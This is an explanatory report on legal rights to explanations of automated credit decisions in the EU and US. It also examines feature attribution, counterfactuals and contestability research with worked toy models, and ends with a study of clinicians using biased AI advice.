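The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 applies to consumer loans, and the AI Act of 2024 applies to AI systems across many sectors. The AI Act classifies some uses as "high-risk". Its Annex III lists many of them, including hiring, access to public benefits and credit scoring, but not fraud detection.

| Provision | When it applies | What it requires |
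|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. | The company explains the procedure and principles it applied to the person's data. |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. | On request, the lender explains the assessment, hears the consumer's views and reviews the decision. |
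| AI Act, Article 13 | A developer supplies a high-risk system. | The developer makes the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. |
| AI Act, Article 14 | An organisation uses a high-risk system. | The system's design allows people to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation relies on most kinds of Annex III system for a decision that significantly harms someone's interests. | The organisation explains the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. |

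Article 18(8) is the most useful of these for a refused borrower. It covers an assessment that merely involves automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. It also gives the borrower a right to human intervention and a review, so they can use the explanation to challenge the refusal. The directive requires member states to apply it from 20 November 2026.

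The directive would probably not have helped CK, because its definition of credit excludes contracts for continuing services that a customer pays for in instalments as she receives them, such as an ordinary phone contract. Her rights would still come from the GDPR.

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act instead serve the people who make decisions with a system's help. They give a loan officer, but not the applicant, a claim to understand the output. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Neither article requires an interpretable model in the strict sense, so a developer could try to comply by adding post-hoc explanations to an opaque one.

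Under Article 86, the lender must tell the applicant what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The explanation could include matters outside the model, such as a rule that overrode its score, but Article 86 may require less detail about the model than the ruling in CK's case does. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

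### Whether Article 86 applies yet

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July, postponed much of the AI Act. The main rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The new date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. The EU's stated reason was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

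Article 86 became applicable on the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Those sections include Articles 13 and 14, while Article 86 is in a later chapter.

But the right may have little effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the article that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet. A court might instead decide that Annex III identifies the systems clearly enough for Article 86 to apply without the postponed article.

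The postponement also delays duties that would make the right usable. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require organisations to tell people that a high-risk system has helped to make a decision about them, or developers to supply the information specified in Article 13. An applicant could therefore have a right to an explanation without knowing that such a system was used, and her lender could lack the information needed to provide one.

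Under the amended transition rule, the AI Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. As worded, the rule would exempt a lender from Article 86 for as long as it kept an old scoring model largely unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption does not affect the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive, so those two laws currently offer firmer protection in credit decisions than the AI Act.

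The same amendment may do more for fairness than for explanation. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the developers and users of other AI systems, subject to the same strict limits. Organisations without data on ethnicity, such as Amsterdam, now have a clearer legal basis for collecting it.

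### The reasons a US lender must give

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant to specific reasons when a lender refuses her credit, closes her account or changes its terms for the worse. The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell her its decision. It must either give the reasons in writing or tell her how to get them. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes official comments on them.

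The reasons must be the main ones and must be accurate. A lender cannot simply tell an applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason, the lender must name it, even if she would not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

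These duties apply whether a person or a computer makes the decision. If a loan officer decides, the reasons must come from the parts of the application that the officer reviewed. If an applicant passes a computer's scoring stage and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. Unlike under the GDPR, there is therefore no need to decide how much human involvement is enough.

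However, the required explanation is limited. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB comments also say that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The comments describe two ways for a lender that uses a credit score to choose the reasons. Both compare the points an applicant received for each factor with an average. The first uses the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the second uses the average among all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

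The choice can change what she learns. Suppose that a lender adds up points for four factors and requires a total of 215:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 55 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Income | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 170 | 220 | 265 |

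Compared with people who just passed, she is furthest behind on existing debt (25 points) and length of credit history (15 points). Compared with all applicants, she is furthest behind on payment history (40 points) and existing debt (30 points). If the lender gives two reasons, it will leave out her payment history using the first comparison and the length of her credit history using the second, even though both lists accurately describe the same score.

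She cannot learn from either list what would be enough to get the loan. If she raised her points for existing debt and length of credit history to the average of those who just passed, her total would be 210, and the lender would refuse her again. The kind of counterfactual the Court of Justice suggested would give her a better target. An advantage of the American notice is that she gets it without having to know about a right of access or fight a company over trade secrets.

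Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points, which is true of a traditional scorecard but not of a neural network. The comments allow other methods that produce substantially similar results, and lenders with a network can use feature attribution. Experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting reasons are accurate enough.

Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a second list if the lender used a credit score in refusing an applicant. The lender must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Under the CFPB comments, this list cannot replace the lender's own reasons for the refusal. For example, a score might be low because of late payments, while the lender refused the loan mainly because of the applicant's income.

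### The circular on complex algorithms and its withdrawal

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that the law applies equally to every technology, so a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. A lender cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defence.

In a note to the circular, the bureau also pointed out that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to check the approximation's accuracy, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. Rudin makes a similar objection, but the bureau's reading went further than her proposed ban, because it could rule out an opaque model even if that model predicted defaults better than any alternative.

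The circular gave three purposes for the duty to give reasons, drawing on court rulings and the law's history in Congress. Lenders should be less likely to discriminate if they know they must explain their decisions. Applicants can learn how to improve their credit, which is recourse, and can correct a mistake if the lender relied on wrong information, which is a form of contestability. The cases so far give the weakest support to the first purpose. Having to give reasons plausibly deters a loan officer from openly using race, but a lender can accurately give "length of residence" as its reason and still not know whether its model wrongly refuses one ethnic group more often than another.

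On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew the circular. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a summary by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counts 67 guidance documents withdrawn in the same notice, including a 2023 circular on how lenders should use the bureau's sample refusal forms. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed the 2022 circular as withdrawn in April 2026.

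The bureau gave three general reasons in its notice in the Federal Register (2025). It wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was cutting back its enforcement and so had less need for guidance. It also believed that nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that were not binding. As the NCLC points out, the bureau did not use the notice to question the content or conclusions of any of the documents.

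The legal duty therefore survived, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires specific reasons. The circular drew its rule about accuracy from Regulation B and the official comments, which the notice did not withdraw. None of these texts contains an exception for models that are too complex to explain. But lenders could no longer expect the bureau to hold them to the circular's reading, and the bureau announced that it would limit its own enforcement to what statutes require. Applicants can still sue under the Act, and other federal regulators and the states have their own enforcement powers.

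### Weaker duties to measure discrimination

The bureau made a more substantial change in April 2026, when it amended Regulation B itself. The law firm Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) lists liability for disparate impact among the areas affected. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking policy disadvantages a protected group without enough justification, even if nobody intended it. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *CFPB Rule Summaries* from NASCUS, the association of state credit union supervisors.

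The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, is challenging the rule in court. Its fellow plaintiffs in the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) are the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. SolasAI sells software that tests models for bias. Lenders have a reason to pay for such tests if they face liability for unequal results, and may stop testing if they don't.

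This matters more for opaque models than the loss of the 2022 circular does. In Amsterdam and Broward County, people found unequal treatment by counting errors in each group. An applicant who receives a notice of reasons may learn that her existing debt led to the refusal, but she cannot see how the same rule affected thousands of other people. If regulators rely on reasons and stop looking at results, they lose the more informative check. Mortgage applicants can also bring disparate-impact claims under the separate Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court recognised in 2015.

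Bank supervision provides another check, as US regulators expect banks to test the models they rely on and track how well they work. New model-risk guidance in April 2026 excluded generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, added a framework for its examiners. This supervision protects banks and their depositors as well as borrowers, but it does not give refused applicants a right to reasons. A bank that used a language model to refuse a loan would still owe the applicant specific and accurate reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, even though the guidance excludes generative AI.

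### Colorado and California

Some US states have passed laws that cover more than credit. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered important decisions about jobs, housing, education, healthcare, insurance, lending and other services. Developers and the organisations using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most organisations using the systems also had to run a risk-management programme and carry out regular impact assessments. People who received an unfavourable decision had the right to be told the main reasons, to correct wrong data and, where feasible, to appeal to a human.

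Business groups objected to the cost and uncertainty of the first set of duties, while consumer and civil rights groups defended the law. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, objecting that it regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. He considered this a departure from most discrimination law. The legislature postponed the Act and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

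The new law drops the special anti-discrimination duties, including the duty of reasonable care, but keeps rights to notice, correction and human review. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but a person who suspects bias will find it harder to prove if nobody was required to check for it in advance.

The remaining rights are valuable when the data are wrong. A woman whose lender recorded her income incorrectly can have the figure corrected and ask a person to review the decision, without having to understand the model. These rights would not help someone whose data are correct but whose group the model wrongly refuses twice as often as other groups, because a reviewer would find no mistake in her file.

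Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decisions from the same date. The state's privacy agency wrote the rules under the state's consumer privacy law. A business that uses automated technology for a significant decision about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare has to tell people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Afterwards, people can ask how the technology worked in their case and what the outcome was, although the business may withhold trade secrets.

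The rules cover only technology that replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making, so companies have an incentive, as they do under the GDPR, to add a person to the process. The privacy law also exempts much of the data that lenders and credit agencies handle, because federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws already cover it. When a lender refuses an ordinary loan in California, the applicant's main right to reasons will therefore usually still come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

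## Testing the explanations given for a refused loan

A lender that uses a neural network can use feature attribution to produce the reasons it gives for a refusal, and the EU's highest court has suggested that a counterfactual may satisfy the right to an explanation. An applicant might use either kind of explanation to improve her chances next time or to argue that the lender was wrong. The easiest way to check whether the explanations are good enough for that is to test them on an invented model with three inputs, where anyone can work out every score by hand.

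### A model with three inputs

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 60, and a typical applicant scores 80. One applicant differs from the typical one in three ways. She has a low income (I), a short credit history (H) and high card use (U), which means she owes a large share of her credit card limits. The table gives the model's score for every combination of these facts.

| What differs from a typical applicant | Change in score | Score | Result |
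|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 80 | Approved |
| I | −10 | 70 | Approved |
| H | −5 | 75 | Approved |
| U | −5 | 75 | Approved |
| I and H | −15 | 65 | Approved |
| I and U | −15 | 65 | Approved |
| H and U | −30 | 50 | Refused |
| I, H and U | −40 | 40 | Refused |

A short history or high card use costs only 5 points by itself, but the two together cost 30. The model in effect deducts an extra 20 points from anyone who has both. If each letter equals 1 when the applicant has that problem and 0 when she doesn't, the whole model is:

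score = 80 − 10I − 5H − 5U − 20HU

The last term is an interaction, like the two-input terms in the pneumonia model, and it makes the applicant's refusal hard to explain with a list of factors. Her low income clearly lowered her score by 10 points, but she lost the extra 20 points because of her history and card use together. A deep network can have a vast number of interactions.

### Dividing the points with Shapley values

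In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players in a game. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the payoff when they join. Since the credit depends on who joined earlier, the rule averages it over every possible order. To explain a model, researchers treat the applicant's facts as the players and her score as the payoff:

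Shapley value of a fact = average over all orders of (score after adding the fact − score just before adding it)

Three facts can join in six orders.

| Order | I | H | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, H, U | −10 | −5 | −25 |
| I, U, H | −10 | −25 | −5 |
| H, I, U | −10 | −5 | −25 |
| H, U, I | −10 | −5 | −25 |
| U, I, H | −10 | −25 | −5 |
| U, H, I | −10 | −25 | −5 |
| Average | −10 | −15 | −15 |

In the first row, for example, low income lowers the score from 80 to 70, the short history lowers it to 65, and high card use lowers it to 40. The extra 20 points count against whichever of history and card use comes later, so on average each accounts for half of them. The lender could tell the applicant that her income lowered her score by 10 points, her history by 15 and her card use by 15, from a typical score of 80 to her score of 40.

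Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, facts with identical effects get identical shares, and a fact that never changes the score gets zero. If a score is the sum of two other scores, each fact's share is the sum of its shares in those two. These properties are attractive for a refusal notice, because the lender has to account for every point.

SHAP applies this rule to machine learning models. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives its basic equation, in which the model's output equals its average output plus one share for each input. The starting point is therefore usually an average over many people, not the output for one typical applicant. The number of combinations grows quickly, from eight for three inputs to more than a billion for 30, so software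 often estimates the shares instead of calculating them exactly.

### How the comparison changes the main reasons

The shares of 10, 15 and 15 explain why the applicant scored lower than a typical applicant. The lender could instead compare her with people who also have a short history but are otherwise typical. They score 75, which leaves only 35 points to explain. Low income accounts for 10 of them and high card use for 25. Her short history gets a share of zero because everyone in the comparison has one.

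| Compared with | Starting score | I | H | U | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical applicant | 80 | −10 | −15 | −15 | 40 |
| Applicants with a short history | 75 | −10 | 0 | −25 | 40 |
| Applicants with high card use | 75 | −10 | −25 | 0 | 40 |

The model and the refusal are the same in every row, but the two largest reasons differ. They are history and card use in the first row, card use and income in the second, and history and income in the third.

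Each list is accurate for its own comparison, so the applicant could not show that any of them was false. If the notice leaves out the comparison, she can't tell what the shares mean. A lender could also avoid mentioning a factor by choosing a comparison group that has it too. A regulator could limit this by prescribing the comparison or making lenders state it. The US comments on traditional scorecards do this only partly, because they allow two different averages.

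### LIME and disagreement between methods

LIME, another widely used attribution method, creates many altered versions of an applicant's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the resulting scores, usually giving more influence to the versions most like her real application, and uses the weights in that sum as the explanation.

If LIME uses the eight combinations in the first table and weights them equally, it gives shares of 10, 15 and 15, the same as the Shapley values. If each difference from the real application instead divides a version's weight by nine, the formula depends mostly on versions that keep the applicant's short history and high card use. The shares then become 10, 23 and 23, which no longer add up to the 40 points she lost. Someone has to choose how quickly the weight falls, and nothing in the model determines which choice is correct.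 LIME also usually creates its altered versions at random, so two runs on the same refusal can give different results.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. Data scientists who took part in the research often settled these disagreements with improvised rules of thumb. If a lender did the same, the reasons it gave an applicant could depend on a data scientist's habits.

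Some methods have better records than others. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten methods from 1 to 5 in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. For stability, which means giving similar explanations for similar cases, LIME got 1 and SHAP got 4. For leaving out only irrelevant facts, LIME got 2 and SHAP got 5. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, based on the literature and revised from a first draft by ChatGPT, so they are a rough guide at best. SHAP's score of 5 is also hard to reconcile with the invented refusal, where changing the comparison gives a relevant fact a share of zero.

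Companies can also deliberately make explanations of this kind misleading.

### What would have changed the result

Counterfactual explanations avoid the problem of dividing the points. The first table shows what would have happened if one fact had been different:

- With a longer history, the applicant would still have a low income and high card use. She would score 65 and get the loan.
- With lower card use, she would still have a low income and a short history. She would also score 65 and get the loan.
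- With a typical income, she would still have a short history and high card use. She would score 50, and the lender would refuse her.

Her income alone therefore made no difference to the result, even though every attribution gave it 10 points. One attribution gave her history zero points, yet a longer history alone would have changed the result.

The Anchors method looks for a short rule that is almost always enough to produce the same decision in similar cases. Here the rule is "short history and high card use", since anyone with both gets a score of 50 or less. For this applicant, the rule is more informative than the Shapley values because it identifies the combination that caused the refusal.

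A second invented lender makes the limits of attribution clearer. Its model has no interaction:

score = 80 − 10I − 15H − 15U

| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant's score | 80 | 80 |
| Applicant's score | 40 | 40 |
| Shapley values for I, H and U | −10, −15, −15 | −10, −15, −15 |
| Score with a longer history | 65, approved | 55, refused |
| Score with lower card use | 65, approved | 55, refused |
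| Score with a typical income | 50, refused | 50, refused |

The two lenders would send her identical attributions. If she paid off her cards, the first would approve her and the second would refuse her again, but she couldn't tell this from the attributions.

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. It covers methods such as SHAP, whose shares add up to the difference in the output and combine in a simple way when models are added together. For moderately flexible classes of model, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a change in an input would raise the output. The theorem shows that these methods can fail on some models, which may not include a typical lender's. But an applicant or regulator who sees only the attribution can't rule out such a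 failure. The researchers point out that running the model repeatedly with different inputs can work better once someone has a definite question.

Günther and colleagues report a related finding from their earlier work, that attributions for individual cases are informative only if the model is simple enough. Their example is a model that predicts heart disease. Raising the age of one patient in the data lowers the predicted risk, because it also changes the SHAP shares of other inputs. But among similar patients the share for age seems to rise with age, so a doctor might wrongly conclude that the model would rate this patient as riskier if older.

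Their mathematics also shows that SHAP can be trusted in this way when a model is additive, like the second lender's model and the simplest version of the pneumonia model. Each input's SHAP share then depends only on that input and shows exactly how the output changes with it. SHAP is most dependable for these additive models, which people can understand without it.

### Advice that stops working

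Counterfactuals suit recourse better than attributions, but an applicant may need months or years to act on a counterfactual. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would get the loan if she had $14,000 in her account. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year and save all of it, so she would reach that balance at 34.

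Her plan assumes that the bank would still approve her when she is two years older and earns more, and that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good as one of exactly $14,000. Both assumptions are reasonable, but either can be false for a complicated model. Even then, the bank's original statement would have been true, since it described someone with exactly $14,000 and no other differences.

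Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss another weakness of counterfactuals as advice. A counterfactual describes a different set of facts but not how to bring it about, and it often ignores how changing one fact affects another. For example, someone who works more to raise her income may also increase her savings. Some researchers therefore want to recommend actions, using a model of cause and effect to predict what each action would change. That would be more useful, but the lender would need to know those causes and effects.

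Günther and colleagues propose a more modest remedy, called an explanation card. The company tests its model and tells the applicant in plain language how far she can rely on the explanation. Their example uses German credit data and a decision tree, a model made of successive yes-or-no questions. The card advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It says the advice will hold if she saves more, but not if she opens a checking account. Her housing does not affect the advice, but a new job or another dependant might.

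For SHAP, the card shows the shares for the 50 most similar people. It also shows how much the model's output changes when only the input in question changes. If the size of that change varies widely from person to person, a doctor knows not to use the SHAP plot to predict what would happen to a patient's score.

A card would help with several of the problems in the invented refusal. The first lender could state its comparison and explain that lower credit card use would be enough for approval at the applicant's current income and history, while a higher income alone would not. The lender, which has the model, would interpret the explanation instead of leaving that to her.

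Cards have limits too. If the explanation is unstable, an accurate card can only show that it is unstable. The applicant also has to trust the company to run the tests properly and report the results fairly. And a card describes only what the model would do, so it offers little to someone who believes the model is wrong about her.

### Seeking a new decision and challenging an old one

An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was right, while one who contests it claims it was wrong. Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes a cooperative lender, but contesting the refusal puts the two sides in conflict. A lender may not want the applicant to find its mistake, since the lender could then lose trust or face a legal claim.

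They argue that the two aims usually need different counterfactuals. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is useless as advice but strong evidence of discrimination. A program that looks for the smallest or easiest change might never produce that counterfactual.

The difference is smaller when the problem is incorrect data. "With lower card use, you would have got the loan" gives the applicant a plan if she really owes that much. If the lender has confused her with someone else, the same sentence shows that the mistake affected the result. But she has to know about the mistake first, and Huang and Grote acknowledge that counterfactuals are an inefficient tool for detecting errors in the data.

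Many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal, and the company normally chooses which to disclose. The first lender could mention only the applicant's short history, which she can do little about, and leave out her card use. Even a company willing to test for discrimination would have many counterfactuals to check. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. The number of combinations of changes roughly doubles with each extra characteristic, so ten characteristics with two values each give 1,023 to test.

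Huang and Grote's solution is to let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. This would also let an applicant check a counterfactual that a company offers under the European court's suggestion. The applicant would still depend on the company to run the same model it used for the decision.

### Why an error nearby is not enough

An applicant might also use an explanation to argue that the model makes no sense. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan raised her score. She could reasonably reply that the model must be wrong, because a larger loan is harder to repay. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines how much such an argument can prove.

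They begin by defining a wrong decision. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know who will, so it approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above some threshold. A refusal can be wrong in two ways. The applicant would have repaid, or her true chance of repaying, given the facts the lender considers, was above the threshold but the lender's model or data led it to estimate a chance below the threshold.

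They proved that standard explanations establish neither. The reasoning is simplest for counterfactuals. Suppose the first lender counts card use above 50% of a person's limit as high, and the applicant is at 51%. The lender refuses her but would have approved her at 50%. She argues that people this similar should get the same decision. If she is right, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the person at 50%.

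The argument from LIME is weaker still. If the true chance of repayment never rises with the size of the loan, an accurate model's estimates can't rise with it either, and a LIME formula in which they do would fit the model badly. If such a formula fits well enough, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere near the applicant. But an estimate can be slightly wrong without changing the decision on any loan.

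| What the applicant can show | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|
| The lender is wrong about whether she would repay | Relevant evidence that the model ignored |
| The lender is wrong about what her facts justify | Incorrect data, or equally good models that disagree |
| The model makes a wrong decision about someone similar | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound intuition |
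| The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that only the first two rows give the lender enough reason to reverse a refusal. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so a mistake about a similar person reveals little about this applicant. The proofs also depend on her intuition, which may be wrong. For example, lenders are entitled to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income can go with unstable earnings.

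The result covers fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections, such as discrimination. If a counterfactual shows that an applicant's race changed the result, she can object without proving that the model's estimate was inaccurate. Freiesleben and colleagues also consider what should overturn a decision, whereas Huang and Grote require only enough evidence of a serious possible error to start a review. A sudden jump from refusal to approval at 50% card use might meet that lower standard, especially if the lender can't explain it. Reviewing every case in which someone can find a nearby error would make less sense, because that could cover almost everyone.

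### Three better grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence for learning more about the applicant's own case. The first comes from retraining the model. Developers make many choices that hardly affect a model's overall accuracy, such as the random numbers used to start training. Rudin argues that when many models are about equally accurate, people can probably understand at least one of them. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude instead that a lender has no good reason to prefer one such model's decision to another's.

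Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If her facts justify approval, 70 of the models are wrong about her. If they justify refusal, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The general rule is:

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

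The disagreement shows that an arbitrary choice of model may have decided her case, which is a very good reason for a person to review it but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal without a review. It does not mean that the lender's refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusal was correct, the lender happened to choose one of the 70 models that got it right.

An applicant can challenge a refusal more directly if the lender used incorrect data, such as an old employment record or a court judgment against someone with the same name. If she can prove that her credit history is long, the first lender's own model would give her a score of 65, and the lender should approve her. To keep refusing her, it would have to argue that its model is unreliable. If the lender had instead recorded her income incorrectly, the correction would raise her score only to 50, and she would still be refused.

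To make this argument, she needs to see her data and run the model with corrected values. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend giving people access to a limited number of such tests, which is similar to Huang and Grote's proposal. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner who found an error in his COMPAS assessment, needed this kind of access.

The third kind of evidence is information that the model did not have. A student flagged for cheating by a detection program might show early drafts and version history. The refused applicant might show that she has paid her rent on time for ten years. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average, and may make fewer, with additional information.

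This is harder to apply to a real lender, which probably has no model that includes rent payments. The applicant has to persuade someone that the new evidence matters enough, and the outcome may depend on how well she argues. The proof also does not address the problem that applicants will send in only favourable evidence, while an ideal model would have the unfavourable evidence too. A lender could partly solve this by deciding in advance which extra evidence it accepts and asking everyone near the threshold for it.

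All three proposals cost money. The lender would have to train extra models, reveal something about how its model works, and pay people to consider new evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without evidence from the lender, the right to contest a decision is almost meaningless, and that a lender unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. They think EU data protection law arguably already gives people rights to this evidence. Checking for incorrect data looks like the best place to start, since it requires no new model and a proven error leaves little to dispute.

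### A justification instead of a technical account

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that a refused borrower needs a justification rather than a technical explanation of how the model produced a score. A justification gives the relevant facts, the legal or contractual rules, and the reasoning that leads from them to the decision.

Górski compares the lender to a judge. People expect a judge to give reasons that they can examine and a higher court can reject, not to describe which neurons fired or what mood he was in. If an expert witness helped, the judge can't simply write that the expert decided the case. In the same way, a bank should not be able to answer a customer by pointing to a credit agency's score. Górski also cites research in which lawyers who saw the output of LIME, SHAP and similar methods were unsure how to interpret it, because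 it looked nothing like the facts and arguments they were used to.

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) support this with an argument from psychology. People tend to see an automated system as expressing the intentions and values of the institution that uses it, so they want to know why the institution thinks the outcome is right as well as how the system produced it.

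In the invented case, the first lender would have to defend the 20 points that it deducts for a short history combined with high card use. It might show that past borrowers with both defaulted far more often than borrowers with only one. The applicant could then ask how many such borrowers there were, or whether they were like her. She could not question the Shapley values in the same way, because they divide the 20 points between the two factors without showing that the deduction is for the combination.

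A judge can reach a verdict on instinct and find respectable reasons afterwards, and a bank could do the same for a score it doesn't understand. Its justification might be persuasive but unrelated to what produced the refusal. The prospect of appeal gives judges some reason to be careful, but most refused borrowers never get a hearing. A justification is therefore safest alongside a faithful account of what the model did, which European law already requires for fully automated decisions.

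### Explanations that discourage appeals

An explanation can also affect whether people challenge a decision at all. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales:

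| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. That benefits someone who has lost a case fairly, but people can feel just as respected when the ruling is wrong. If explanations discourage appeals against wrong rulings as much as appeals against right ones, more mistakes will stand. The reported results do not separate right rulings from wrong ones, and the participants were only imagining a case.

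Another experiment suggests that the worry is justified. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made decisions with advice from an AI that they had been told lacked a crucial piece of information, which they had. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its advice, and 81.3% when they also saw a brief account of its reasoning. A longer account had about the same effect. The increase is small, but it occurred where people had good reason to rely on their own knowledge. A refused applicant who knows something that the lender's model did not use is in a similar position.

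Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes had affected the people whose cases went through them.

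## How doctors use AI advice when it comes with an explanation

In a randomised experiment with 457 US clinicians, there was little sign that explanations helped them notice when an AI system's advice was wrong. Many people expect explanations to help doctors, who see them before making a decision and can still reject the advice. The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* holds that clinicians must be able to interpret AI recommendations before they will trust them, particularly in life-or-death situations, but more trust helps patients only when the advice is right.

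### An experiment with a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous loss of lung function. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

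Each clinician diagnosed two cases without AI, and 73.0% of these diagnoses were correct. They also diagnosed six cases with a model's rating for each disease. In three of these cases, the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and in the other three, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to also see a saliency map, or heatmap, of the X-ray. The other 231 saw only the ratings.

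The table adds the changes that Jabbour and colleagues report to the 73.0% baseline.

| Source of the advice | Accuracy with ratings only | Accuracy with ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

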